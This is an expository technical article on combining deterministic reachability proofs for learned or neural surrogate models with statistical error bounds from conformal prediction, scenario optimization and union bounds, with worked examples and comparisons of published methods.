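# Combining statistical model-error bounds with deterministic reachability proofs

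## Reachability proofs, learned models and statistical error bounds

Reachability analysis takes equations for a system, such as a drone or a chemical reactor, and a range of starting conditions, and computes a region that provably contains every state the equations allow over some period of time. If the region contains no obstacles, no solution of the equations hits one. Increasingly, the equations come from a neural network that learns from data how the machine moves, so the proof covers the network rather than the machine. Extending the result to the machine requires a bound on the network's error. That bound usually comes from a finite number of recorded runs and holds only with some probability. The combined guarantee about the real machine therefore depends on both a deterministic proof and a statistical estimate.

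### Reachable sets and overapproximations

A dynamical system consists of a state, which is a list of d numbers, and a rule for how the state changes. A quadrotor drone typically needs twelve numbers (position, orientation, and the rates at which both change). The rule is either a differential equation ẋ = f(x), which gives the rate of change at each instant, or a map x_{t+1} = g(x_t), which gives the state at the next time step. Many models add a disturbance, such as wind, for which the engineer knows only the limits. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time t as all states the system can occupy at t, from any starting state in a given initial set and under any admissible disturbance. The reach tube is the sequence of these sets over the time horizon.

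For example, suppose a water tank cools according to ẋ = −x, where x is its temperature in degrees above the room's and time is in hours. The solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−t). If the tank starts between 9 and 11 degrees above room temperature, the reachable set after one hour is the interval from 3.31 to 4.05.

Most systems of interest have no such formula. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many of them, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Tools therefore compute a sound overapproximation, which is a set proved to contain every reachable state of the model. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that every trajectory from the initial set ends inside the computed set, but the computed set may also contain points that no trajectory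 reaches. Suppose the tank has to be below 4.2 degrees after an hour. The enclosure [3.3, 4.1] proves that it will be. The enclosure [3, 5] is also sound, but it is too wide to prove this. An enclosure that is larger than necessary can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot produce a false proof of safety.

### How set propagation works

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a neural network verifier for control problems, describes the basic method for discrete time. The method computes a set that contains every successor of the initial set, treats that set as the new starting set, and repeats. It is sound because each set contains all successors of the one before, so together the sets cover every trajectory. Keeping the sets tight is harder, because the slack added at one step becomes part of the input to the next and can grow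 quickly.

How quickly the computed set outgrows the true one depends on the shape the tool uses to store its sets. The simplest shape is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Suppose a system in the plane starts from a square and rotates every state by 45 degrees per step. The rotated square no longer lines up with the axes, so the smallest box around it has twice the area. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box has doubled in area at each step and is now 256 times its original size. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

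A zonotope is defined by a centre point c and a list of direction vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators. It contains every point of the form c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ with each λ between −1 and 1. Applying a rotation or any other linear map to the centre and each generator gives the exact image of the zonotope. Nonlinear systems still require approximation, because their reachable sets are generally not convex, while zonotopes always are.

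Taylor models handle curvature better. A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x lies within x + [−0.021, 0.021]. The polynomial helps when the same variable appears twice. Bounding x − sin x with plain intervals gives [−0.5, 0.5] − [−0.48, 0.48], or roughly [−0.98, 0.98], because intervals don't record that the two terms move together. With the Taylor model, the x terms cancel, leaving only the remainder [−0.021, 0.021].

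*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool built on this representation. For a differential equation, DiffReach divides the horizon into short time steps and constructs a polynomial approximation of the solution on each one by repeatedly substituting the current approximation into the integral form of the equation. To find a valid remainder, it picks a candidate interval, runs the substitution once more with that interval attached, and checks whether the new remainder fits inside the candidate. If it does, a fixed-point argument shows that the true solution lies inside the enclosure. If it doesn't, the tool widens the interval and tries again.

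Pushing Taylor models through many neural network layers either gives loose bounds or takes a great deal of computation, so DiffReach uses CROWN for the network. CROWN finds two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above across a whole region of inputs. DiffReach forces both functions to have the same slope, which makes the pair a linear Taylor model. The tool can then pass sets between the network and the differential equation without reducing them to boxes.

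The difference in tightness is large. On a quadrotor with known equations, a competing tool based on interval propagation returned reach tubes of infinite volume in up to 95% of cases because the numbers overflowed. For six coupled quadrotors with a total of 72 state dimensions, DiffReach's sets over 100 steps took about 0.2 seconds to compute and were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling misses some reachable states, so the real excess is probably a little smaller. Long horizons remain hard, and in continuous-time quadrotor tests five times longer than the standard ones, the median certified volume was 18.6 times the sampled one, even among only the cases where it stayed finite. Splitting the initial set into pieces reduced this ratio to 6.2.

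### Neural ordinary differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), an idea that dates from 2018, is a differential equation ẋ = g(x) in which g is a neural network. The network outputs the state's rate of change rather than the next state, and a numerical solver integrates it to produce a trajectory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assume that g is Lipschitz continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input), which guarantees that a solution exists.

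Neural ODEs are a natural choice of surrogate model, the learned, analysable model that stands in for the real system in the proof. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) notes that people commonly train neural ODEs on sample data to approximate physical systems, and that the trained models tend to have more parameters than they need, which makes reachability harder to compute. Shen and Chou allow for a neural ODE when no usable analytical model is available, as in some robotic manipulation tasks.

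A reachability tool can treat a trained neural ODE like any other differential equation with an explicit right-hand side. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues enclosed the reachable sets of nonlinear neural ODEs with zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes. Their methods are now part of the verification toolbox NNV, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest version. The proof therefore poses no special problem in principle, because it is a theorem about g, which is an explicit formula.

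That theorem covers only the model, not the real system. Suppose the equation ẋ = −x for the water tank was learned from data, and the real tank is better insulated and follows ẋ = −0.7x. The proof that the temperature falls below 4.2 degrees within the hour is still valid for the model. But the real tank, started between 9 and 11 degrees, ends the hour between 4.47 and 5.46 degrees, so every run breaks the limit. A finer set representation or a shorter time step would not have exposed the mistake, because the computation uses only the learned equation.

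Several papers acknowledge that reachability guarantees apply to the model and may not hold for the real system. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, write that guarantees from standard reachability analysis are "valid only on the given model dynamics". Shen and Chou describe their own guarantees as being "with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model error to the reachable sets. Althoff and colleagues write that results carry over to the real system if the model captures all its behaviours, which usually requires a model that includes uncertainty.

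To decide how much uncertainty to allow for, the engineer needs a bound on the residual, the measured difference between what the real system does and what the surrogate model predicts, on trajectories not used in training. A low training loss is not enough, because it is an average over the trajectories used to fit the network, and an average can hide large errors on a few of them.

### Split conformal prediction

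Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error margin around the output of any predictive model, even an inaccurate one. Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for autonomous systems and recommend it because it scales to complex systems and is easy to understand. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) develop in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Split conformal prediction is applied to a surrogate model as follows.

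1. Train the surrogate on one part of the data and then freeze it.
2. Take n other trajectories of the real system, the calibration data, which had no influence on the training.
3. For each of them, run the surrogate from the same initial state and reduce the residuals to a single number, the score. A typical score is the largest residual at any time step. A high score means that the surrogate predicted that trajectory badly.
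4. Choose the miscoverage α, the allowed probability that a new trajectory exceeds the error threshold.
5. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold q.

The score of a new trajectory is at most q with probability at least 1−α. This coverage guarantee holds for any n, any surrogate and any error distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also gives an upper bound. If ties between scores have probability zero, coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the method is only slightly conservative.

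With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈95.95⌉ = 96. The 96th smallest of 100 scores is the fifth largest.

The proof of this guarantee takes only a few lines and assumes only that the n calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a finite collection. Because the surrogate is frozen, the same fixed function maps each trajectory to its score, so the n+1 scores are also exchangeable.

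For simplicity, we assume that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. If every ordering is equally likely, the new score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank from 1 (smallest) to n+1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n+1). Because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), this probability is at least 1−α. In the example it is 96/101, or about 95.05%. The naive choice, the 95th smallest of the 100 calibration scores, would have given 95/101, or about 94.06%, which is below the required 95%. The "+1" is there because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores.

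The argument does not depend on the size or shape of the errors, or on the quality of the surrogate. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that coverage holds even when the scores are random noise. However, a poor surrogate makes the guarantee less useful because it produces large scores and hence a large q. The upper tail of the errors matters most for q. Hashemi and colleagues found the usual mean-squared training loss poorly suited to this, since it can leave a heavy tail of rare large errors, so they train their surrogates to reduce a high quantile of the error instead.

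Exchangeability is also why training trajectories cannot be reused as calibration data. The surrogate was fitted to them, so their scores tend to be lower than a new trajectory's. For the same reason, each trajectory contributes only one score, however many time steps it has. Successive states of a run depend on each other and come in a definite order, so a thousand measurements from one run cannot replace a thousand runs.

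The number of calibration trajectories, n, limits how small α can be. If α is below 1/(n+1), the required rank exceeds n and the procedure sets q to infinity, which is a valid but useless bound. A finite threshold requires at least 19 calibration trajectories at α = 0.05 and at least 999 at α = 0.001. The coverage probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new trajectories (marginal coverage), so the threshold from a particular calibration set can have coverage below 1−α.

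Conformal prediction is also used in verification to bound a neural network's own outputs. Tumlin and colleagues offer a probabilistic mode in NNV for networks too large for exact analysis. It samples inputs, runs the network on them and derives a conformal bound from the results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes this mode as scaling better but giving only probabilistic guarantees. This bound replaces the proof about the network, whereas calibrating a surrogate against trajectories of the real system keeps the proof and measures the surrogate's error, which the proof does not cover.

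### Other sources of statistical bounds

Conformal prediction fixes the violation probability and uses the data to set the threshold. In the holdout method, the engineer instead fixes the threshold, or a whole candidate reachable set, then draws n fresh trajectories and counts the violations to bound their probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) states that, with confidence 1−δ, the true violation probability is at most the largest p for which this many violations or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. With no violations in 100 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the bound is just under 3%.

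Scenario optimization uses the samples to design the set, looking for the smallest one of a chosen form, such as an ellipsoid, that contains all sampled outcomes. It may discard a few extreme outcomes to get a smaller set. The bound on the violation probability depends on the number of samples, the number discarded and the number of parameters the optimizer could adjust. When the threshold is the only adjustable parameter, discarding the four largest of 100 scores leaves the fifth largest as the threshold, which is the same q as in the conformal example. Dietrich and colleagues prove this kind of equivalence in general for suitably matched settings.

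Gaussian process confidence bands bound the unknown dynamics directly. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Conditioned on measurements, it gives a best estimate of the unknown function and a standard deviation at each state, and the band extends some multiple of that deviation on either side of the estimate. Under suitable assumptions about the function's smoothness and the measurement noise, the band contains the true function at all states in a region simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than a bound on one new trajectory, but it depends on assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. Dietrich and colleagues list Gaussian processes among the methods whose data requirements grow exponentially with the state dimension.

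### The question

In the tank example, the proof gives a deterministic bound: the surrogate's temperature after one hour lies between 3.31 and 4.05 degrees for every starting temperature between 9 and 11 degrees. Suppose the engineer also records 100 runs of the real tank, with starting temperatures spread evenly over that range. The largest gap between prediction and measurement in each run is between 1.16 and 1.42 degrees, and the fifth largest of these gaps is about 1.40. This threshold holds with 95% probability for a new run that resembles the recorded ones, so some runs may exceed it. What can the engineer claim about the real tank from these two results together?

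## How an error bound and a reachability proof combine

The engineer can combine the two results by widening the surrogate's interval by the threshold of 1.40 degrees at each end. The widened interval, from 1.91 to 5.45 degrees, contains the real tank's temperature after an hour with probability at least 95%. Part of it lies above the limit of 4.2 degrees, so the engineer can no longer prove that the tank gets below the limit, which is the right outcome because the real tank never does.

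Inflation means enlarging the surrogate's reachable sets by the error bound so that they also cover the real system. It works the same way for a whole reach tube and for states with many dimensions.

### The joining step

Let x₀, x₁, …, x_N be a trajectory of the real system over N time steps. Let x̂_t be the surrogate's prediction for step t from the same initial state x₀. The residual at step t is e_t = x_t − x̂_t. The reachability tool supplies sets R₁, …, R_N such that R_t contains x̂_t for every x₀ in the initial set. The calibration data supply a threshold q. The inflated set at step t consists of all points within distance q of some point in R_t.

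Let E be the event that the residual is at most q at every step of the run. If E occurs, the real trajectory stays inside the inflated tube at all N steps, so the probability of staying inside is at least P(E).

To prove this, take any run for which E occurs. Its initial state lies in the initial set and the tool's sets are sound, so x̂_t lies in R_t at every step. The real state x_t equals x̂_t + e_t, and e_t has length at most q, so x_t lies within q of a point in R_t and is therefore in the inflated set. This holds at every step, so the whole run stays in the inflated tube. Containment therefore occurs whenever E does, so it is at least as probable as E.

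If the calibration guarantees P(E) ≥ 1−α, then the inflated tube contains the real system's state at all of these steps with probability at least 1−α. If the tube also contains no unsafe state, the real system reaches an unsafe state at any of these steps with probability at most α.

The reachability proof shows containment for every run in E, so it uses none of the allowed failure probability. It requires that the initial state lie in the initial set and that the inflation match the score. If the score is the largest error in any coordinate, the inflation must add a box, because a ball of radius q would leave out the corners. The guarantee covers only the instants at which the engineer compared prediction and measurement. With one temperature reading per minute, E does not bound the error between readings, even if the surrogate's own tube covers every instant.

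A run can miss its prediction by more than the threshold and still end inside the inflated interval. In the tank example, with starting temperatures spread evenly between 9 and 11 degrees, about 4.5% of runs miss their prediction by more than the threshold, but only about 1.2% end the hour outside the interval. A run that starts at 10.95 degrees misses its prediction by 1.41 degrees but ends at 5.44, inside the interval, because its prediction was slightly below the top of the surrogate's range. The probability of containment is therefore usually higher than the guaranteed minimum.

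The argument does not limit how far a run can go once it leaves the tube. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods in general. A set that contains a new trajectory with the prescribed probability need not be close to the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set.

### Where the error bound has to hold

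The joining step also works when something other than the system's dynamics is unknown. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies a vehicle with known equations of motion and a known controller, whose state a neural network estimates from camera images. The perception error v_t is the difference between the estimate and the true value. The bound η(x) on this error can vary with the state x.

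The theorem has two premises. The first is that, with probability at least 1−α, the perception error stays within η(x_t) at every step of the run. The second is that a reachability tool has computed worst-case sets of states, allowing the error to take any value up to η. If both hold, the vehicle stays inside these sets at every step with probability at least 1−α. This is because a state can be outside its worst-case set only if the perception error has already exceeded its bound during the run, which happens with probability at most α.

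The first premise concerns only the states x₀, x₁, … that the vehicle visits. This is enough to keep the vehicle inside the computed sets. The initial state x₀ lies in the initial set. If the error at x₀ is within its bound, x₁ lies in the first computed set. If the error at x₁ is within its bound, x₂ lies in the second, and so on. The tool applies the bound to every state in each set only because the visited states are not known in advance. The guarantee would therefore still be valid if the camera failed completely in part of the tube, as long as runs rarely go there.

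The theorem needs the error bound to hold only at the states the new run visits, which makes the statistical task much easier. A reach tube contains many states that no run visits, partly because it is an overapproximation, and calibration runs provide no data about the error there. A bound that holds at all states at once, such as a Gaussian process band, would also work but is stronger than necessary. The weaker premise requires the calibration runs to come from the same closed loop as the new run, so Waite and colleagues collect their data with the controller they verify.

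Different choices of E can have the same probability but produce very different tubes. Waite and colleagues tested this on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They blurred the camera images, which made the perception error depend strongly on the car's position. All their bounds used α = 0.05 and covered 90 steps. With one bound for the whole state space, the largest reachable set was 0.94 wide, almost the entire distance from start to goal. Bounds that varied with time reduced this to 0.225, and dividing the state space into seven regions, each with its own bound, reduced it to 0.115. The computation with regions took about five times as long as the one with time-varying bounds, because the tool had to follow separate branches whenever a set overlapped several regions.

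Waite and colleagues chose the boundaries of these regions by numerical optimization. They got the best result by giving more weight to errors early in the run. With seven regions, this weighting alone reduced the largest set from 0.145 to 0.115. An early error passes through the dynamics at every later step, so it has more time to widen the sets.

### Adding the error once or at every step

In the tank example, the engineer computes the reachable set first and then adds the error to it. In the mountain car example, the error enters the computation at every step, because each wrong estimate changes the controller's next action. When the surrogate replaces the dynamics, the engineer can use either method.

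Suppose a surrogate multiplies a one-dimensional state by 0.9 at each step, starting from the initial set [0.8, 1.2]. The horizon is N = 10, and states of 1.4 or more are unsafe. The surrogate's reachable set at step t is [0.8·0.9^t, 1.2·0.9^t], which shrinks to [0.279, 0.418] by step 10.

To measure the trajectory residual, the engineer starts the surrogate at the real initial state, runs it for ten steps without correction, and compares its predictions with the real states. The score is the largest gap at any step. If calibration gives q = 0.1, the engineer widens each finished interval by 0.1 at both ends. The upper edge is then 1.2·0.9^t + 0.1, which is 1.18 at step 1 and falls after that. It never reaches 1.4, so the real system stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 1−α.

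For the one-step residual, the engineer restarts the surrogate at the measured real state before each step, so the residual is r_t = x_{t+1} − 0.9x_t. The score is again the largest value over the ten steps, and suppose the threshold is 0.03. While E holds, the real system obeys x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + r_t with r_t between −0.03 and 0.03. The reachability tool handles r_t like any other bounded disturbance. By step t, these disturbances can have moved the state by at most

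0.03 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^{t−1}) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^t),

which is about 0.195 at step 10.

| Step | Surrogate alone | Trajectory threshold 0.1, added once | One-step threshold 0.03, added at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.720, 1.080] | [0.620, 1.180] | [0.690, 1.110] |
| 4 | [0.525, 0.787] | [0.425, 0.887] | [0.422, 0.890] |
| 10 | [0.279, 0.418] | [0.179, 0.518] | [0.084, 0.614] |

The one-step sets are narrower for the first three steps and wider from step 4 on. At step 10 they are 1.56 times as wide. They still leave a larger margin for this safety question, because the state comes closest to 1.4 at the beginning, where the one-step bound adds only 0.03.

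The one-step sets grow because the reachability computation must allow for ten errors of maximum size in the same direction, but real errors often cancel. If the errors at different steps are independent and have the same standard deviation, their accumulated effect at step 10 has a standard deviation 2.15 times that of a single error, while the worst case is 6.5 times the largest single error. The trajectory residual measures the accumulated effect, including any cancellation. In this example, a trajectory threshold computed from the same runs at the same α cannot exceed 0.195, because no run's trajectory score is more than 6.5 times its one-step score. The advantage shrinks when the surrogate's errors are consistently in one direction, as in the tank example, because they cancel little.

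Feeding the error in at every step produces a model with a disturbance term, which an engineer can simulate or use to design a new controller. This approach is also the natural choice when the uncertain component is inside a control loop, as the camera is in the mountain car.

The engineer can also work in the opposite order, starting with the model error that the reachability proof can tolerate. In the example, the tube stays below 1.4 for any trajectory threshold under 0.32, or for any one-step threshold up to about 0.15. The engineer can fix the trajectory limit of 0.32 in advance, then apply the holdout method to fresh runs to bound the probability of exceeding it. The same bound applies to the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

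### Neural surrogates for unknown systems

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) applied the trajectory version to systems for which they had recorded or simulated runs but no equations. They trained a neural network to predict the whole trajectory from an initial state, computed the network's reachable sets, and enlarged these sets using calibration runs.

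Their network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each of many pieces of its input space. Their analysis represents the network's output with star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can also use linear inequalities to restrict the combinations of generators. An exact algorithm splits the set wherever a unit switches between its two linear pieces. A faster algorithm encloses the result without splitting but gives wider sets. Both algorithms are sound, meaning that the sets they compute contain every output the network can produce from the given inputs.

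The surrogate in the experiments is a network trained to predict a single step, with copies chained together to cover the horizon. The chaining doesn't affect the guarantee, because the chained network is still a fixed function of the initial state and the calibration compares its final predictions with real trajectories. The residuals therefore include any errors that build up along the chain. The surrogate is deterministic even when the real system is noisy, so the residuals also include the effect of the noise, which makes them larger.

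One test system was an adaptive cruise controller with six state variables, covering the positions, speeds and internal states of two cars. Calibration used 40,000 runs of 50 steps each. Training took two hours, and computing and inflating the tube took about ten seconds. Changing the allowed failure probability between 1% and 10% barely changed the running time, since it only changes which residuals serve as thresholds.

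The 2023 version used a separate threshold for each state variable at each time step and combined them with a union bound, which requires each threshold to be very strict. In their 2024 paper, Hashemi and colleagues replaced these thresholds with a single score for the whole run. They multiply each of the run's dN residual components, one for each variable at each step, by a positive scaling factor c_j and take the largest result as the score. If a run's score is at most q, then every component j of that run is at most q/c_j. The inflation therefore adds a box with half-width q/c_j in component j, and the joining step applies with a single event E.

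The components need scaling factors because they have different units and different typical errors. A position error of 0.1 metres and an angular error of 0.1 radians are not comparable, and a single unscaled threshold would have to be large enough for the worst component. The factors are learned together with the network, then adjusted on another set of runs. Each component's new factor is set using the largest ratio between its error and the run's overall score. This leaves the score of every run in that set unchanged but shrinks the box in the components whose errors never determined a score.

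On a two-dimensional oscillating system with α = 0.05, 95.05% of new runs had a score within the threshold, very close to the 95% target. The share that stayed inside the inflated tube was slightly higher, at 96.31%, for the same reason as in the tank example.

For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 steps, predicting all 1,200 numbers at once was impractical. The network was instead trained on every second step, and linear interpolation filled in the rest. The interpolation was built into the network's last layer, so the reachability analysis covers it, and the calibration residuals were measured at all 100 steps. A bad interpolation would therefore only have widened the tube.

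### Three scores for one model

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters when the surrogate stays the same. The surrogate is a linear model fitted by least squares, x̂_{t+1} = Ax̂_t + Bu_t, where u_t is the control input. Its prediction for a run starts at the run's real initial state and uses the same inputs. Propagating a zonotope of possible initial states and a zonotope of allowed inputs through the model gives nominal sets that contain the prediction for every run whose initial state and inputs lie in those zonotopes.

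Their main score is the largest trajectory residual across all state variables and steps, after each residual is divided by its standard deviation over the training runs. The threshold q is therefore measured in standard deviations, and the inflation at each step grows with the typical error at that step. In the running example with independent errors, this scaling would make the inflation at step 1 less than half that at step 10, which removes the main weakness of a constant threshold. Scaling matters even more when some variables are noisier than others. When one of five variables had 20 times as much noise as the others, the final set's volume was 554 times larger without scaling.

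The second score uses one-step residuals, so the set at step t contains t error terms, one for each step, instead of a single term. On a system with five state variables and a horizon of five steps, this made the final set 11 times larger in volume, equivalent to being about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. This width ratio is similar to the one in the running example.

An older method includes uncertainty about the model itself in every step. It keeps all linear models consistent with the data and a known noise bound, and it multiplies the current set by this whole family each time. Even when Huang and colleagues gave it the true noise bound, which their own method does not need, its final sets were 2.6 times as large as theirs for one kind of noise and 47 million times as large for another. However, the older method covers every noise sequence within the bound, whereas the calibrated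 sets have to cover only 95% of runs. Gaussian noise has no finite bound, so the older method does not apply to it.

The third score measures how far the real state lies from the nominal set, without using the prediction. It is the smallest inflation of the set that would have contained the run. In the tank example, the score is the distance from the real temperature to the surrogate's interval instead of to the run's own prediction. The threshold drops from 1.40 to 1.37 degrees, and the share of runs outside the inflated interval rises from 1.2% to 4.5%, close to the allowed 5%. In the five-variable system, this direct calibration reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of almost six.

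Direct calibration changes what the reachability proof contributes. The event E is now containment itself, so no implication remains to prove. The calibration would work even if the nominal sets were wrong, because the threshold would grow until the sets contained enough runs. Huang and colleagues also tested a version with no model, which draws a box around the average training state at each step and scales it to fit the calibration runs. Its final set was slightly smaller still, and it contained 97.7% of new runs from the same distribution.

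If an engineer only wants a region that contains 95% of future runs under unchanged conditions, the reachability proof may be unnecessary. With the trajectory residual, the proof also shows that, for all initial states and input sequences within the stated limits, any run whose residual stays within the threshold stays in the tube. This is why the trajectory residual, the first score, works much better with a new controller.

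The argument does not depend on the linear model. For a nonlinear system, Huang and colleagues fitted a separate linear model, with an offset, at each time step, and the same proof applied. A single linear model for all steps would also have given a valid guarantee, but its final set was 2.8 times as large, and the ratio rose to 67 when they made the system more nonlinear.

Sensor noise requires an extra step because calibration compares predictions with measurements, while the guarantee is meant to cover the true state. Huang and colleagues assume a known limit that the sensor error rarely exceeds. They enlarge the initial set by this limit because the prediction starts from a measured state, then enlarge the final sets by the same amount so that they cover true states as well as measured ones. This correction requires some information about the sensor, because otherwise any measurement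 would be consistent with any state.

### Bounds that do not match the proof

A statistical error bound can be combined with a reachability proof only if it bounds the same event that the proof assumes. Two earlier methods paired bounds computed from samples with a model or a proof, but did not quite meet this condition.

DryVR, a verification tool for automotive systems (Fan, Qi and colleagues, *DRYVR*, 2017), uses a simulator directly, without a surrogate. It runs the simulator from a few starting points and encloses each run in a tube wide enough to contain the runs from all nearby starting points. The width comes from a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two runs can drift. For two runs that start a distance r apart, the bound after time t is r·K·e^(γt), and the tool learns K and γ from simulated runs.

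Fan and colleagues prove that the verification is sound if the learned function is correct for all pairs of runs. Their statistical result is weaker because it guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, only that the function is correct for all but a small fraction of sampled comparisons. A function that fails on a small fraction does not satisfy the premise of the soundness theorem, so the two results do not give a probability that the whole tube is correct. In practice, functions learned from over 20 simulated runs held at more than 99.9% of test points.

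Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, bounded the one-step error of a simple robot model and added it to the model as a disturbance. For small wheeled robots at a remote-access laboratory, they computed the bound by scenario optimization on 600 observations. With 95% confidence, it held for at least 99.5% of randomly drawn states and commands. They then designed controllers in simulation with random disturbances of up to this size. All 40 test runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on a four-legged robot succeeded.

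The bound covers only a single step from a randomly drawn state, but the simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps. An error bound that fails in 0.5% of steps would fail about once in a 200-step run. Simulating random disturbances also doesn't cover the worst case, which a reachability proof would cover. The hardware results are encouraging, but they do not follow from the one-step bound alone.

The same difficulty appears in *From Global to Local*, where Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify starting states from which a learned drone-racing policy safely reaches its goal. They simulate pairs of runs from nearby starting points and record the largest distance between paired runs at each time step. Each distance bounds the drift at its own step with failure probability at most α. The certificate combines the safety margins from all steps, so its proof needs every distance bound to hold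 in the same run. The theorem gives α as the failure probability for the whole run, but the proof as written does not support this.

Scenario optimization can treat all the distances as unknowns in a single problem, whose solution is again the largest observed distance at each step. The guarantee then limits the probability that any of these bounds fails, but it requires more samples. Smith and colleagues use a formula in which (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples are enough for m unknowns. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, it gives 317 pairs of runs for one distance and 677 for ten.

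The alternative is to keep a separate bound for each step and add up their failure probabilities. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal bounds to learned dynamics. It allows either separate bounds or a single bound for the whole trajectory, and describes the single bound as more efficient.

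## Adding up failure probabilities over time steps, regions and properties

The joining step requires a single event E, in which the error stays within its bound for the whole run. An engineer who calibrates a separate bound for each time step, state variable or sensor has many events, and the proof holds only if all of them occur in the same run. The union bound is the simplest way to put an upper limit on the probability that at least one of them fails to occur.

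### The union bound

Suppose a new run breaks the jth of m error bounds with probability p_j. The probability that the run breaks at least one of them is at most p₁ + … + p_m.

This follows from counting how many bounds each run breaks. The count is at least one for every run that breaks any bound, and zero for all others. The share of runs that break at least one bound therefore cannot exceed the average count, which is p₁ + … + p_m.

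The argument doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters for trajectories because a large error at one step usually continues at the next. The sum is exact when no run breaks more than one bound. If the same runs break all the bounds, the true probability equals the largest p_j, and the sum overstates it by up to a factor of m.

To keep the sum of the failure probabilities at α, the engineer can allow each of the m bounds a miscoverage of α/m. With d state variables and N time steps, there are dN residual components, so each one gets α/(dN). If d = 6, N = 50 and α = 0.05, each of the 300 components gets 0.05/300, or 1/6,000. Conformal prediction with n calibration trajectories gives a finite threshold only if the miscoverage is at least 1/(n+1), so the engineer needs at least 5,999 trajectories, compared with 19 for a single score covering the whole run.

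There are options in between, where several components share a threshold and the score is the largest residual among them.

| Thresholds | Number | Miscoverage for each | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per variable and step | 300 | 1/6,000 | 5,999 |
| One per step | 50 | 1/1,000 | 999 |
| One per variable | 6 | 1/120 | 119 |
| One for the whole run | 1 | 1/20 | 19 |

Separate thresholds usually also make the tube wider than necessary. With exactly 5,999 calibration runs, the threshold for each component is the largest residual in the data, so a new run breaks a bound only if it sets a record for the largest residual in at least one component. Exchangeability makes the new run equally likely to be any of the 6,000 runs, so its chance of holding a record is the average number of record holders divided by 6,000. If 300 different runs held the 300 records, that chance would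 be 5%. But a run with a large error at one step is likely to hold the records at neighbouring steps too. If 30 runs hold all the records, the failure probability is 0.5%, a tenth of what the engineer would accept.

The increase in width depends on how often large errors occur. For a Gaussian residual, lowering the miscoverage from 1/20 to 1/6,000 raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.76 standard deviations. If the probability of an error larger than r is proportional to 1/r³, the same reduction makes the threshold 6.7 times as large. A single score avoids this increase entirely only if all the components fail together. If the 300 Gaussian residuals were independent, their maximum would also need a threshold of about 3.76 standard deviations, because independent failures rarely coincide.

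### Weighting the time steps

Scoring each run by its maximum error replaces the 300 events with one. The threshold on this score accounts for overlap between failures, because a run with many large errors still contributes only one score. But errors tend to grow over time, so the last few steps determine the plain maximum, and the inflation is too wide at the early steps.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves this by multiplying the error at each step t by a weight w_t before taking the maximum over all steps. If the calibrated threshold is q, the error bound at step t is q/w_t, so steps with large errors should get small weights.

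An optimizer computes the weights from a separate set of runs. It minimizes the (1−α) quantile of the scores, subject to the weights being nonnegative and adding up to one. Without the requirement that they add up to one, it could set every weight to zero.

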